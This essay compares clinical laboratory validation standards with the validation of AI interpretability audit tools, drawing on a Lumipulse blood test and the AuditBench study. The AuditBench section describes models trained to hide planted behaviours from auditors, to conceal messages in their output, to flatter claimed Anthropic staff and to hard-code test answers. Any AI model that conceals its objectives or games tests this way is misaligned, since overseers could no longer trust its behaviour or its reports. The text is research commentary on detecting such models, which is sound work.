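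Testing a tool on a compiled network is the closest thing the field has to weighing out a known amount of a substance, and it has the weakness that chemists call a matrix effect. Real blood contains fats and proteins that a pure solution lacks, so a test can read the solution correctly and the blood wrongly. CMS therefore expects a laboratory that uses calibration material to establish a test's performance to show that the matrix effect is minimal. A compiled network is small and orderly compared with a commercial language model, which represents a huge number of concepts in overlapping patterns. A tool that fails on the compiled network is probably no good, but success there is only weak evidence that the tool works on the commercial model.

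Researchers can also compare two methods on the same model, as a laboratory does with split samples. An early and much-studied circuit in the small language model GPT-2 helps the model complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In a later, stricter test, the circuit recovered only a fraction of the effect that the original measure had suggested. This comparison assumes that one of the two methods has already proved accurate. Otherwise, a disagreement does not show which method is wrong, and agreement may only mean that both learned from the same flawed examples.

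A separate CMS provision lets laboratories document the accuracy of a test for a new analyte with research showing that its results correlate with patients' symptoms and illness. They must still determine the test's precision, detection limit, specificity and interfering substances. An auditor could similarly check whether a probe's score rises in models that behave deceptively. But this is evidence of clinical validity, which depends on a reference standard for the model's true state. And if the score does not match the behaviour, it is hard to tell whether the probe misread the activations or correctly measured a pattern unrelated to deception.

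The remaining option is to let the procedure define the quantity. Prothrombin time, a common blood-clotting test, is the number of seconds that plasma takes to clot after someone adds a reagent. No substance in the blood corresponds to those seconds, and CMS does not require laboratories to verify calibration for the test. For years different reagents gave different times for the same patient. The solution was to convert each result into an international normalised ratio (INR):

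INR = (patient's time ÷ normal time)^ISI

The international normalized ratio (INR) is calculated with an exponent, the international sensitivity index, which comes from comparing each reagent with an international standard. Doctors use the INR to adjust doses of the anticoagulant warfarin, and decades of patient outcomes support the thresholds they use.

A probe score could likewise be defined as the number produced by a probe built by a stated procedure from a stated set of examples. Developers could put their probes on a common scale by scoring a shared set of transcripts. Anyone who adopted this definition would have to stop claiming that the score measures deception itself. This is probably the most defensible option for probes at present, since it assumes nothing about what deception looks like inside a network. But it makes the other characteristics more important, because a score defined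 only by a procedure is worthless if the procedure gives a different result each time.

### Precision over twenty days

A laboratory that measures one blood sample ten times in an hour will usually get ten similar results. The same sample may give a different result a week later, when the room is warmer, the reagent is older and a different technician is on duty. CMS therefore expects a laboratory to assess variation within a run, between runs, between days and between operators when establishing a test's precision.

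The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which writes consensus protocols for laboratories, has a standard experiment for testing how closely repeated measurements agree. In the third edition of its *Evaluation of Precision of Quantitative Measurement Procedures* (2019), a laboratory measures the same sample on 20 days, with two runs a day and two replicates in each run, giving 80 results. CLSI replaced that edition with a new one in December 2025. *Evaluating Assay Precision* (Chesher, 2008) advises using samples at two or more concentrations, since a test can be steady at high concentrations and erratic at low ones.

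The design is meant for developers. A laboratory that only needs to verify a developer's claim can use a much smaller one, with five replicates a day for five days, according to MLO's *CLSI updates method evaluation standard on user verification of precision*.

The 80 results allow a statistician to separate the sources of variation, which add up as variances (squared standard deviations):

total variance = variance between days + variance between runs + variance between replicates

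Replicates in the same run differ only through replicate error. The averages of runs on the same day differ through run-to-run variation plus the replicate error that remains after averaging, so the statistician subtracts that error to estimate run-to-run variation. The statistician estimates day-to-day variation the same way, by subtracting the run and replicate variation that remains in the daily averages.

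Westgard, in *A Pet Peeve about Precision*, complains that many of the validation studies presented at a large laboratory conference covered only variation within a single run, which is the easiest kind to measure and generally the smallest. An interpretability result from one trained tool on one set of prompts has the same limitation.

For an audit tool, the nearest equivalent of testing on a new day is rebuilding the tool with a new random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Lan and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders with different seeds can learn different features from the same model. A feature called "lobbying" in one autoencoder may have no clear counterpart in another. Simple linear probes are less sensitive to the seed because their training usually has a single best solution, so a rebuild should also draw a new sample of training examples.

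New prompts are the equivalent of a new run. The auditor draws a second set from the same pool, and the score should change little if the tool measures a property of the model rather than just responding to the particular questions. The last source of variation is repeating the same prompts on the same model. Repetition adds almost no variation for a probe that reads fixed text, but it can add a lot when the target model writes its own replies or an activation oracle answers in words, because both generate text partly at random.

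The auditor is another source of variation. CMS waives the operator check for fully automated systems that do not depend on the user, and a probe with a fixed threshold might qualify. A method that relies on an auditor to browse a dictionary and pick out suspicious features would not, so two auditors should examine the same model separately, and the tool's precision estimate should include their disagreement.

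### A worked example

Consider an invented probe that gives a model a score from 0 to 100, with a cut-off of 50 for further investigation. Its developers rebuild it 20 times, draw two sets of prompts for each rebuild and run each set twice. The analysis produces a mean square, a standard measure of scatter, for each level: 141 between rebuilds, 41 between prompt sets and 9 between repeats. The variances follow by subtracting the level below and dividing by the number of results in each group:

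- repeated runs: 9, a standard deviation of 3 points
- prompts: (41 − 9) ÷ 2 = 16, a standard deviation of 4 points
- rebuilding: (141 − 41) ÷ 4 = 25, a standard deviation of 5 points

The total variance is 50, so the overall standard deviation is about 7.1 points, not the 12 that simple addition would give. Suppose a target model's long-run average is 60, which is 10 points above the cut-off. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a repeat of the whole procedure would put the model below the cut-off about 8% of the time. Developers who had measured only the variation between repeated runs would have used the 3-point standard deviation and expected this about once in 2,300 repeats.

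If a developer knows only that the model scored 60 once, the chance that an independent second reading falls below 50 is about 16% rather than 8%, because the first reading also contains error.

Knowing the sources of error also shows where extra effort would help. Averaging the scores from four sets of prompts run through one build of the probe lowers the standard deviation only to 5.6 points and the 8% risk to about 4%, because the error from that build affects all four scores equally. Averaging four scores from separate builds, each with its own prompts, lowers the standard deviation to 3.5 points and the risk to about 0.2%.

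Variation between builds matters even if a developer builds the probe once and never rebuilds it. Its repeated scores would agree more closely, but the error from that build would remain as a constant bias that nobody could detect by repeating the test with the same probe. Laboratories have the same problem with batches of reagent, so the regulations require them to run control samples after a complete change of reagents, before testing patients with the new ones.

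A small number of rebuilds gives a very poor estimate of spread. With three rebuilds, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times the estimate. With twenty, it runs from about three-quarters to one and a half times the estimate. Training twenty linear probes costs very little, but training twenty sparse autoencoders for a leading model could be very expensive. A developer that can afford only three should report the wide interval along with the score.

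### Blanks and the dead salmon

The detection limit is the smallest amount of a substance that a test can distinguish from a blank, meaning a sample with none of it. Laboratories commonly calculate it in two steps:

limit of blank = average of blanks + 1.645 × standard deviation of blanks

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × standard deviation of a weak sample

About 5% of blanks will exceed the first limit by chance, and about 5% of samples at the second limit will fall below the first. If the invented probe's scores averaged 20 for blanks, with a standard deviation of 4, and had a standard deviation of 5 for weak samples, the limits would be about 27 and 35. A score of 30 would be evidence of a weak version of the property, because fewer than 1% of blanks would score that high. But a model that averaged 30 over many runs would still score below 27 about a quarter of the time and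 be classed as a blank, so the developer could not rely on the tool to detect a signal that weak.

Weak samples are harder to make from models than from blood, which a technician can dilute. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some of their behaviours using 40,000 invented documents, and a developer could train further copies on 10,000 or 1,000 to see when the tool stops detecting the behaviour. This would control the strength of the behaviour only roughly, since a quarter of the documents may not produce a quarter of the behaviour.

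The choice of blank matters even more, as an experiment in neuroscience showed. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan with a method that was common at the time. The analysis found spots of apparent brain activity. The method tests thousands of small volumes of the brain separately, so some will appear active by chance. The spots disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

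The same arithmetic applies to a dictionary of features. The sparse autoencoder in the study by Basu and colleagues had 16,384 features. If an auditor tested each feature for an association with deception and accepted any result with less than a 1 in 1,000 probability of arising by chance, they would expect about 16 false discoveries even if no feature were associated with deception. A simple correction for the number of tests would lower the threshold to about 3 in a million.

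As Lan and colleagues summarise it, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even of spurious patterns. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

Some of these artefacts would survive a correction for multiple tests. Lan and colleagues cite research by Heap and colleagues (2025) in which automated labelling produced seemingly interpretable features from randomly initialised transformers, which had not learned anything. One likely reason is that even an untrained network gives different words different activations, so a dictionary can pick out legal vocabulary because it appears in the text. Researchers argued publicly about what the finding implied. It makes a readable label poor evidence that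 a feature reflects something the model learned, though it does not show that features in trained models are meaningless.

Several blanks are therefore necessary, because each detects a different fault:

| Control | What it means if the control also gives a strong result |
|---|---|
| An untrained network of the same design | The score reflects the text and not what the model has learned |
| A probe trained on scrambled labels | The probe is flexible enough to fit almost anything |
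| Random directions or unrelated features | The effect is not specific to the named concept |
| An ordinary model from the same family | The score does not separate models with the property from models without it |

An untrained network is the easiest blank to obtain but the weakest test, much as pure water is an easier blank than healthy blood. Some published work would have benefited most from the control with random directions. In the experiment by Basu and colleagues, the named medical concepts corrected 17 errors, which might have looked like a modest success without that control.

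Laboratories keep running controls after validation. For most tests that give a number, the regulations require two control samples of different concentrations on each day of testing, and for tests that give a yes or no, a positive and a negative one. Staff must treat the controls exactly as they treat patients' samples. CMS does not accept an electronic self-check as a substitute, because it covers only part of the process. An auditor could do the same by running a model with a planted behaviour and an ordinary model through the whole audit alongside the target. Confirming that the software ran without errors would be like the electronic self-check, because it would cover only part of the audit.

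Another provision requires a laboratory that uses calibration material as a control to take it from a different batch than the one that set the cut-off. Otherwise the control would confirm the cut-off almost automatically. Reusing data in this way is a common mistake in machine learning, so developers who choose a probe's threshold on one collection of transcripts should check it on another.

### Interfering substances

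Substances other than the one being measured can interfere with a test. Fat in the blood can make a sample cloudy, broken red cells can release compounds that react with the reagent, and medicines can do either. The laboratory has to document these effects using product information, published research or its own experiments.

A probe for deception may react to fiction, formal language, long answers or a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Laboratories usually check for this kind of interference by dividing a sample, adding the suspected substance to one half and comparing the results. An auditor could apply the same method by rewriting 200 transcripts in a formal tone, without changing their meaning, and comparing each pair of scores. If formal wording raised the invented probe's score by 6 points on average, an honest model's score would rise from 45 to 51, which is over the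 cut-off. Adding more prompts in the same formal style would not reduce this error, because the same shift would affect all of them.

Interference can also hide a signal. Lan and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a feature that seems to represent a concept fails to activate on some examples of it because another feature activates instead. A dishonesty feature might not activate on financial fraud if the dictionary also had a fraud feature. An auditor who inspected only the texts that strongly activate the dishonesty feature would miss these cases, so the check has to start from known cases of dishonesty and count how many activate the feature.

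Rephrasing is a useful test for circuits too. Lan and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's behaviour can change substantially with the prompt format, and they recommend repeating an analysis with several prompt templates, datasets and seeds. A list of interfering substances is never complete. Chemists have decades of reports on which drugs disturb which tests, but the list for a new probe starts with whatever its developers think of.

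### Range and normal values

Every test has upper and lower limits beyond which its figures are unreliable. If a laboratory measures a concentration above the upper limit, it can dilute the sample and test again, or report only that the value exceeds the limit. For most quantitative tests, the regulations require the laboratory to verify this range at least every six months, using a minimum value, a midpoint and a value near the maximum.

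An audit tool needs limits for both its scores and its inputs. Many probes convert their output to a probability that flattens out near 0 and 1, where large differences in the activations hardly change the score. A probe built on 2,000-token conversations may also be used on a 200,000-token record of an AI agent's work. Software will return a number in either case, but a well-designed tool would return "out of range" for the long record until someone had tested the tool at that length.

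The reference interval is the range of values normally found in healthy people, usually the middle 95%. It has to suit the patients, because normal values can differ with age and sex. The common recommendation is to set it by testing at least 120 healthy people. About 1 healthy person in 20 will fall outside a 95% interval, so a result slightly beyond it is weak evidence of illness.

A developer would have too few independent models to set a reference interval for model scores. A model family may have only a handful of releases, and 120 fine-tuned copies of one release would be more like 120 siblings than 120 unrelated people. The developer would also have to assume that its ordinary models were healthy. If they had all acquired the same hidden objective from the same training method, their scores would define the normal range and the tool would flag none of them. A reference interval for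 transcripts is more realistic, because a developer has millions of them and can have people read a sample, but it would only support claims about which transcripts are unusual.

### The heart-attack audit

The characteristics on the CLIA list concern the result a laboratory reports. A research claim about a mechanism can go wrong in more ways, which Lan and colleagues illustrate with an example that appears to be invented, as they cite no study for it. In it, doctors use a language model to decide whether short patient descriptions contain signs of a heart attack. Researchers claim to have found the components that do the reasoning, which would let developers update only those components when medical guidelines change.

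The researchers used activation patching. They took descriptions with symptoms such as chest pressure, and made corrupted copies in which other phrases replaced the key symptoms. They then ran the model on a corrupted copy but overwrote one component's activations with those from the original. If the model moved back towards "urgent", they credited the component k with a score:

Δ(k) = F(patched) − F(corrupted)

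F is whatever measure of the model's answer the researchers choose.

The imagined auditors define the target behaviour and fix the model version, code, seeds and evaluation set. They read the data and confirm that the corrupted texts are still fluent and lower the rate of correct answers. They retrace how the researchers narrowed the search to particular components, record the clean, corrupted and patched results, and reproduce the main findings on held-out cases with new seeds. All the checks succeed, and the reproduced effects are similar in size to the originals.

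The flaw is in F. The researchers had measured only the probability of the word "urgent". A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so the probability of one word can rise just because unrelated words have become less likely. The following figures are invented to show how:

| | "Urgent" | "Non-urgent" | All other words | Logit of "urgent" minus logit of "non-urgent" |
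|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 9% | 24% | 67% | −1 |
| Patched | 24% | 67% | 9% | −1 |

The patch has nearly tripled the probability of "urgent", but the logit for "non-urgent" still exceeds the logit for "urgent" by the same amount as before, so the model would still send a patient with chest pressure home. When the auditors recompute the study using the difference between the two logits, several components that had looked important show no effect or a negative one. They conclude that hospitals cannot use the finding and that the researchers must repeat the study with better measures, chosen in advance.

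This study would have passed a precision test, since new seeds and new cases gave the same effects. But it measured the wrong quantity, and repeating it could not have revealed that. The recommended replacement, the difference between two logits, ignores all other words, so it would not detect a patch that made the model stop answering the question. An auditor should probably calculate both measures and also record the model's answer.

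Lan and colleagues use the case to argue for a standing system of review. Researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results on a shared platform, since these would otherwise be lost in chat servers and social media threads. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines that anyone could challenge with evidence. Software would record which results each claim depends on and, if a measure such as the one in the heart-attack study were discredited, would warn everyone relying on it. Barez and colleagues also note recent calls for interpretability claims that other researchers can falsify and reproduce.

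They anticipate the objection that the field is too young and changes too fast for standards. They answer that general approaches such as patching and steering are likely to last, and that early drafts will at least show where researchers disagree. They also caution that their proposal has no community of users yet and that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

The proposed guidelines are much less specific than CLSI's protocols. Lan and colleagues advise checking whether the same features appear across several training runs, but do not set a number of runs or an acceptable level of disagreement, and they state that specific guidelines were not their aim. CLSI could specify 20 days, two runs and two replicates because laboratories broadly agreed about what they were measuring and how much error a doctor could tolerate. The tolerable error for an audit tool would have to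 come from its intended use. A probe that sorts transcripts for reading can have a standard deviation of 7 points and still save its users time, but a probe that helps decide whether to release a model would need a much smaller standard deviation or a much wider margin around its cut-off.

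## Showing that the tool's results match the true state of the model

A probe's score may have no connection with whether a model deceives people, even if the score is nearly the same across twenty rebuilds, is unaffected by formal wording and stays low on an untrained network. To find out, someone has to run the tool on models whose true state they already know and count how often the result is right. A clinical performance study does this for a diagnostic test.

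### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) covers tests with a positive or negative result. Its recommendations are not binding, but they describe what the agency's reviewers expect. Researchers give each person in a sample from the intended-use population both the new test and the reference standard, then compare the results. The reference standard can combine several methods, as it does for the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*. The researchers have to specify the rule for combining them, and that rule must not use the new test's result.

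When a reference standard is too expensive or invasive to use on everyone, the FDA recommends using it on some of the participants and adjusting the statistics. If no standard exists, an expert panel may be able to construct one, ideally before anyone collects a specimen. If that isn't possible, the company has to compare its test with another test that may itself be wrong, and can report only positive and negative percent agreement, the shares of the other test's positive and negative results that the new test matches. These are calculated the same way as sensitivity and specificity, but the FDA wants different names because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

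The obvious comparator for an interpretability tool on a deployed model is a behavioural audit, but people want interpretability tools mainly for the cases that behavioural audits miss. A probe that caught those cases would disagree with the audit, and so would a probe that was simply inaccurate. The FDA guidance says that statistics cannot determine which has happened. High agreement would be easier to interpret, but it would suggest that the probe adds little.

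The FDA advises against estimating a test's accuracy by investigating only the cases where it disagrees with another method, a practice the agency calls discrepant resolution. Suppose 100 transcripts in a collection contain a deliberate falsehood. A probe and a behavioural classifier both flag 50 of them, the classifier alone flags another 20, the probe alone flags 10, and both miss the remaining 20. The probe's true sensitivity is 60%. If people read only the transcripts on which the two methods disagree, they will count the 20 that both missed as honest, and the probe will appear to have found 60 of 80, or 75%. Reading the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements would allow an unbiased estimate.

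The guidance also warns against a comparator that includes the new test. If a safety team concludes that a model is deceptive partly because a probe flagged it, the team cannot cite that conclusion as evidence that the probe works.

The choice of participants can distort the results as much as the choice of comparator. A study that includes only very healthy and very sick people leaves out the cases that are hardest to diagnose, which makes the test look better than it is. The FDA calls this spectrum bias, and enrolling more of the same kinds of people does not reduce it. The agency also recommends testing the final version of the device with several users of varying expertise.

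Every estimate needs a 95% confidence interval. In the guidance's example, a test that finds 44 of 51 people with the condition has a sensitivity of 86.3%, with an interval from 74.3% to 93.2%.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's pathology

In May 2025 the FDA cleared the first blood test to help diagnose Alzheimer's disease, the Lumipulse G pTau217/β-Amyloid 1-42 Plasma Ratio. Its maker, Fujirebio Diagnostics, had applied in September 2024 (FDA, 2025). The test measures the concentrations of two proteins in the blood and divides one by the other. A high ratio suggests that the patient's brain contains amyloid plaques, the protein deposits characteristic of the disease. Doctors could already detect plaques with a positron emission tomography (PET) scan, which is expensive and involves radiation, or by testing spinal fluid, which requires a needle in the lower back.

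FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* limits the test's intended use to people aged 50 and over who come to a specialised clinic with signs of cognitive decline, though the agency's press release gives the age as 55. The summary also states that the test is not for screening and that a positive result does not establish a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease.

The study had 499 participants. For 152 of them, the comparator was a PET scan that two trained readers judged blind, with a third reader to settle disagreements. For the other 347, it was an earlier spinal-fluid test from the same company. The blood test has two cut-offs, and ratios between them count as indeterminate:

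| Blood test result | Comparator positive | Comparator negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 201 | 18 | 219 |
| Indeterminate | 49 | 49 | 98 |
| Negative | 5 | 177 | 182 |
| Total | 255 | 244 | 499 |

Of the people with a positive blood test, 201 of 219, or about 92%, had plaques according to the comparator. Of those with a negative one, 177 of 182, or 97%, did not. These are predictive values, and FDA described them correctly in its announcement. Patient Care Online's *FDA Clears First Plasma-Based Assay to Aid Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* reported the same two figures as positive and negative percent agreement, which are different quantities. Agreement starts from the comparator's results, so the calculation runs down the columns of the table instead of along its rows, and the answer depends on what happens to the 98 indeterminate results:

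| Treatment of indeterminate results | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 201/206 (97.6%) | 177/195 (90.8%) |
| Counted as positive | 250/255 (98.0%) | 177/244 (72.5%) |
| Counted as negative | 201/255 (78.8%) | 226/244 (92.6%) |

Leaving out indeterminate results gives the most flattering pair of figures, so the 2007 guidance warns against it and suggests also reporting the figures with those results counted as positive and then as negative. Almost 20% of the study's patients had indeterminate results, and exactly half of them had plaques, so the result didn't help their doctors judge whether plaques were present. But having an indeterminate range also makes the positive and negative results more reliable. An audit tool could have one too, if its developers reported how many models fell into it.

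The weakest part of the study is probably the comparator. The blood test and the spinal-fluid test both measure β-amyloid 1-42, and Fujirebio calibrated the blood version against its own spinal-fluid assay, so a shared error could make the two agree more often than they should. The positive likelihood ratio is the share of people with the condition who test positive, divided by the share of people without it who test positive. It was about 12 against the PET scans and 10 against the spinal-fluid test, with wide intervals around both. Because the ratio was no higher against the spinal-fluid test, there is no sign that the shared measurement inflated the blood test's apparent accuracy.

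The samples came from several earlier research cohorts, according to Innolitics (2025), which indexes FDA device files. They included many people in the difficult middle of the range, including 154 with mild cognitive impairment and 49 who had noticed a decline themselves. The FDA also broke the results down by age, sex and race. Only 60 participants were African American, and 17 of them tested positive. The comparator agreed with 15 of those 17 results (88%), but the confidence interval runs from 68% to 97%.

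Fujirebio also tested 240 people with normal cognition, and 18% of them were positive, including 6 of the 10 who were over 80. Some may have had plaques without symptoms. Under the 2007 guidance, a company could not report the share who tested negative as the test's specificity, because these people are outside the intended-use population. AI developers should follow the same rule. If a probe is meant for leading commercial models, any low scores it gives hundreds of small or untrained networks are control results and should not count toward its specificity.

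### AuditBench

Each of AuditBench's 56 models combines one of 14 behaviours with one of two planting methods (sample conversations or invented documents) and one of two kinds of concealment training. Sheshadri and colleagues told every model that it was PRISM-4, an invented assistant from an invented company. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when the conversation appears to be generating training data.

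Both kinds of concealment training began with an automated attempt to extract confessions from a model playing the same part as the target. In the milder version, the researchers trained the target on those conversations with the confessions rewritten. In the stronger version, called KTO, they also showed it the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. They then tested each of the 56 models in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and every one displayed it more strongly than the original model.

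The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in most configurations, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to at most ten predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether any of them captured the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of target model and tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

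| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unscaffolded | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behavioural auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

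Text completion gives the target raw text to continue, without conversation formatting. Prefilling makes the target begin its reply with words the auditor has chosen. "Scaffolded" means that another model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, so the agent did not have to think of them. The three most successful tools all work without access to the model's activations.

The five interpretability tools were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, activation oracles and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words they would predict. Their usefulness depended on how the target model had been trained. With the milder concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on invented documents, but success stayed at about 34% on models trained on sample conversations. On models with the stronger concealment training,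 the tools did worse than ordinary chat by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

The success of the best tool, scaffolded text completion, also depended heavily on the training method. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with the milder concealment training, and 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall rate was 58%, which implies that it succeeded in only about 31% of audits of the conversation-trained models. On the hardest group, which combined conversation training with KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

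Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. For a target that cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers, the sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competition problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles. The agent never used unscaffolded text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools. The success rates therefore measure how well one particular auditor did with each tool, much as the accuracy of the HIV swab depended on who used it.

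Interpretability tools did help in individual cases. With ordinary chat, only 1 of 16 audits of one document-trained model found its opposition to AI regulation. The sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 by revealing features about governance, and activation oracles raised it to 14. Two of the scaffolded tools each reached 15.

### Reading AuditBench as a submission

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools, and it does that well. Judging it as evidence for certifying a tool, a purpose they did not claim for it, shows which parts of a performance study are still missing.

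| Element | Lumipulse study | AuditBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | PET scan or spinal-fluid test | The record of what researchers planted |
| Cases with the condition | 255 people | 56 models |
| Cases without it | 244 people | None |
| Indeterminate results | 98, reported separately | No such category |
| Population | Patients with cognitive decline, from several cohorts | Versions of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B |

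The reference standard is the strongest item. The researchers knew what each model was before any tool examined it, so no tool's result could influence the reference standard. The judge's instructions contained only the planted behaviour and the agent's predictions, so the judge could not favour a particular tool.

The most serious gap is in the third row. Sheshadri and colleagues report no audits of models without a planted behaviour, so nobody can calculate specificity for any of the tools. Such audits would also have been hard to score under this design, because the instructions state that PRISM-4 definitely has a planted behaviour and encourage the agent to submit close to the maximum number of predictions. An agent auditing an ordinary model under those instructions would probably return several false findings. Even a successful audit can include nine wrong predictions out of ten, and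 a developer that investigated them all would spend most of its time on the wrong ones.

One result suggests that false alarms could be common. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on those confessions. The steering tool had the lowest success rate in the table, and its specificity might be just as low.

Adding ordinary models would be difficult because the original Llama model has quirks that Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove, so an auditor who reports one of them may be right. A performance study would need a definition of the concerning property that separates a planted loyalty to a country from an ordinary political slant. Someone would then have to check the ordinary models against that definition before calling them free of the property.

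The ordinary models should also have gone through similar training. During quality checks, Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts and found that in about a fifth of them the target had continued past the end of its answer and written the user's next message. Almost all of these came from models with KTO training, because about 11% of the KTO training pairs mistakenly had a user's message in place of the desired answer. The researchers fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. If they had compared the faulty models with the original Llama, a tool could have separated the two groups perfectly by detecting this bug.

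A better control would be a sham-trained model. The developer would give it the same number of invented documents or conversations as the planted model and the same concealment training, but with nothing concerning in them. The auditors would receive planted, sham and untouched models in random order, without knowing how many of each, and would be allowed to report "nothing found".

AuditBench also does not separate development from testing as fully as a regulatory submission would require. The researchers refined their tools on 12 models covering six behaviours, and their results include all four versions of at least two of those behaviours. Excluding all six behaviours would leave 32 models with eight behaviours for an independent test.

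### How many models would be enough

Suppose a developer ran a better tool on a similar collection and it found every planted behaviour. If its true sensitivity were s, the probability of finding all of n independent cases would be sⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of s at which that probability falls to 5%:

s = 0.05^(1/n)

With no misses, the lower bound on sensitivity is 95% for 56 cases and 81% for 14. By the same formula, a developer would need 29 independent cases and no misses to show that sensitivity is at least 90%, or 59 to show that it is at least 95%. A single miss would lower the bound more in a small study, from 81% to 70% for 14 cases but only from 95% to 92% for 56.

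The 56 models in AuditBench share 14 behaviours, so the right figure is somewhere between the two bounds. Statisticians handle such groups by calculating an effective number of cases:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of models per behaviour, which is 4, and ρ measures how similar the results are for models that share a behaviour. If ρ is 0, their results are no more alike than those of unrelated models, and the effective number is 56. If ρ is 1, they always give the same result, and the effective number is 14. The published results suggest a value in between. The agent with ordinary chat found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 audits across its four models but the tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64, so the results clearly depend on the behaviour. They also depend on the training method, which makes the four models for each behaviour less alike. With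 ρ at 0.5, the effective number would be about 22 and the lower bound about 87%.

Repeating audits of the same model adds even less. The FDA's guidance assumes one sample per patient and refers companies with several per patient to the agency's statisticians. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 58% of its 896 audits. If those audits were all independent, the margin of error would be about 3 points. If every audit of the same behaviour gave the same result, it would be about 26 points. Comparisons between tools are more reliable than either margin suggests, because every tool was tested on the same models.

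The formula also assumes that the cases are a random sample from the population of interest, but nobody has a list of possible hidden behaviours to sample from. The researchers chose these 14 and could not include a behaviour that nobody had thought of. A lower bound of 95% would therefore apply to behaviours like the ones they planted, and a regulator would have to judge how far it extends to other behaviours.

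The same calculation applies to specificity. Showing that it is at least 95% would require testing the tool on 59 independent ordinary models without a false alarm. Developers would run short of unrelated models, as they would when setting a reference interval.

### What a positive result would mean

Even a tool with good, well-measured accuracy could produce mostly false alarms. The positive predictive value follows from the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence, which is the share of models that have the property:

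PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose an audit tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, the tool flags 45 of them along with about 47 of the other 950, so 49% of its positive results are correct. At other prevalences the same tool gives quite different values:

| Prevalence | Positive results that are correct | Negative results that are correct |
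|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 90% |
| 5% | 49% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 15% | 99.9% |

The high figures for negative results are less impressive than they look, because at a prevalence of 5%, someone who cleared every model without testing it would be right 95% of the time.

Lumipulse had a positive predictive value of 92% in a study where 51% of participants had plaques. Given its positive likelihood ratio of 10.7, that value would fall to about 36% in a population where 5% had plaques. In AuditBench the prevalence is 100%, so a tool that flagged every model would have a perfect positive predictive value.

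Nobody knows the prevalence of hidden objectives in AI models. Counting them would require a reference standard that works on deployed models, and a well-hidden objective is by definition one that existing methods tend to miss. The unit to count is also unclear, because a developer may produce thousands of intermediate versions and a handful of releases, and a flaw in its training method could give all of them the same objective. Past releases may also be a poor guide to new ones, since training methods change quickly.

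Epidemiologists can estimate prevalence from an imperfect test by correcting for its errors:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the tool above flagged one of 20 release candidates, or 5%, the estimated prevalence would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for the one positive result. If its specificity were 99%, the estimate would be about 4.5%. The estimate depends almost entirely on specificity, which AuditBench does not supply and which 20 models are far too few to estimate.

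It is more practical to report likelihood ratios, which the FDA's guidance also recommends and which do not depend directly on prevalence. The invented tool has a ratio of 90 ÷ 5, or 18, so a positive result multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by 18. A sceptic who started at a probability of 1% should raise it to 15%, while someone who started at 20% should raise it to 82%. Both can accept the same evidence about the tool and still disagree about the model. Developers could reduce such disputes by recording their estimate before the audit, so that they cannot lower it after an unwelcome result.

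### Planted and natural behaviours

The most obvious objection is that the models in the study are artificial. Researchers planted each behaviour over a short period, after the model was otherwise complete, whereas a hidden objective that arose by accident might develop over months of training and be spread widely through the network. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that this kind of narrow training changes a small and readable part of the model's activations. A tool could do well by detecting those changes and still fail on a behaviour with a more diffuse origin.

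AuditBench contains some evidence for this objection. Text completion works best on the models trained on documents, probably because it prompts them to reproduce something like those documents. In one case, an auditor succeeded by having the target write the user's messages, and the target produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, as the users in its training data had done. Both tools may be finding traces of how the behaviour was planted more than the behaviour itself.

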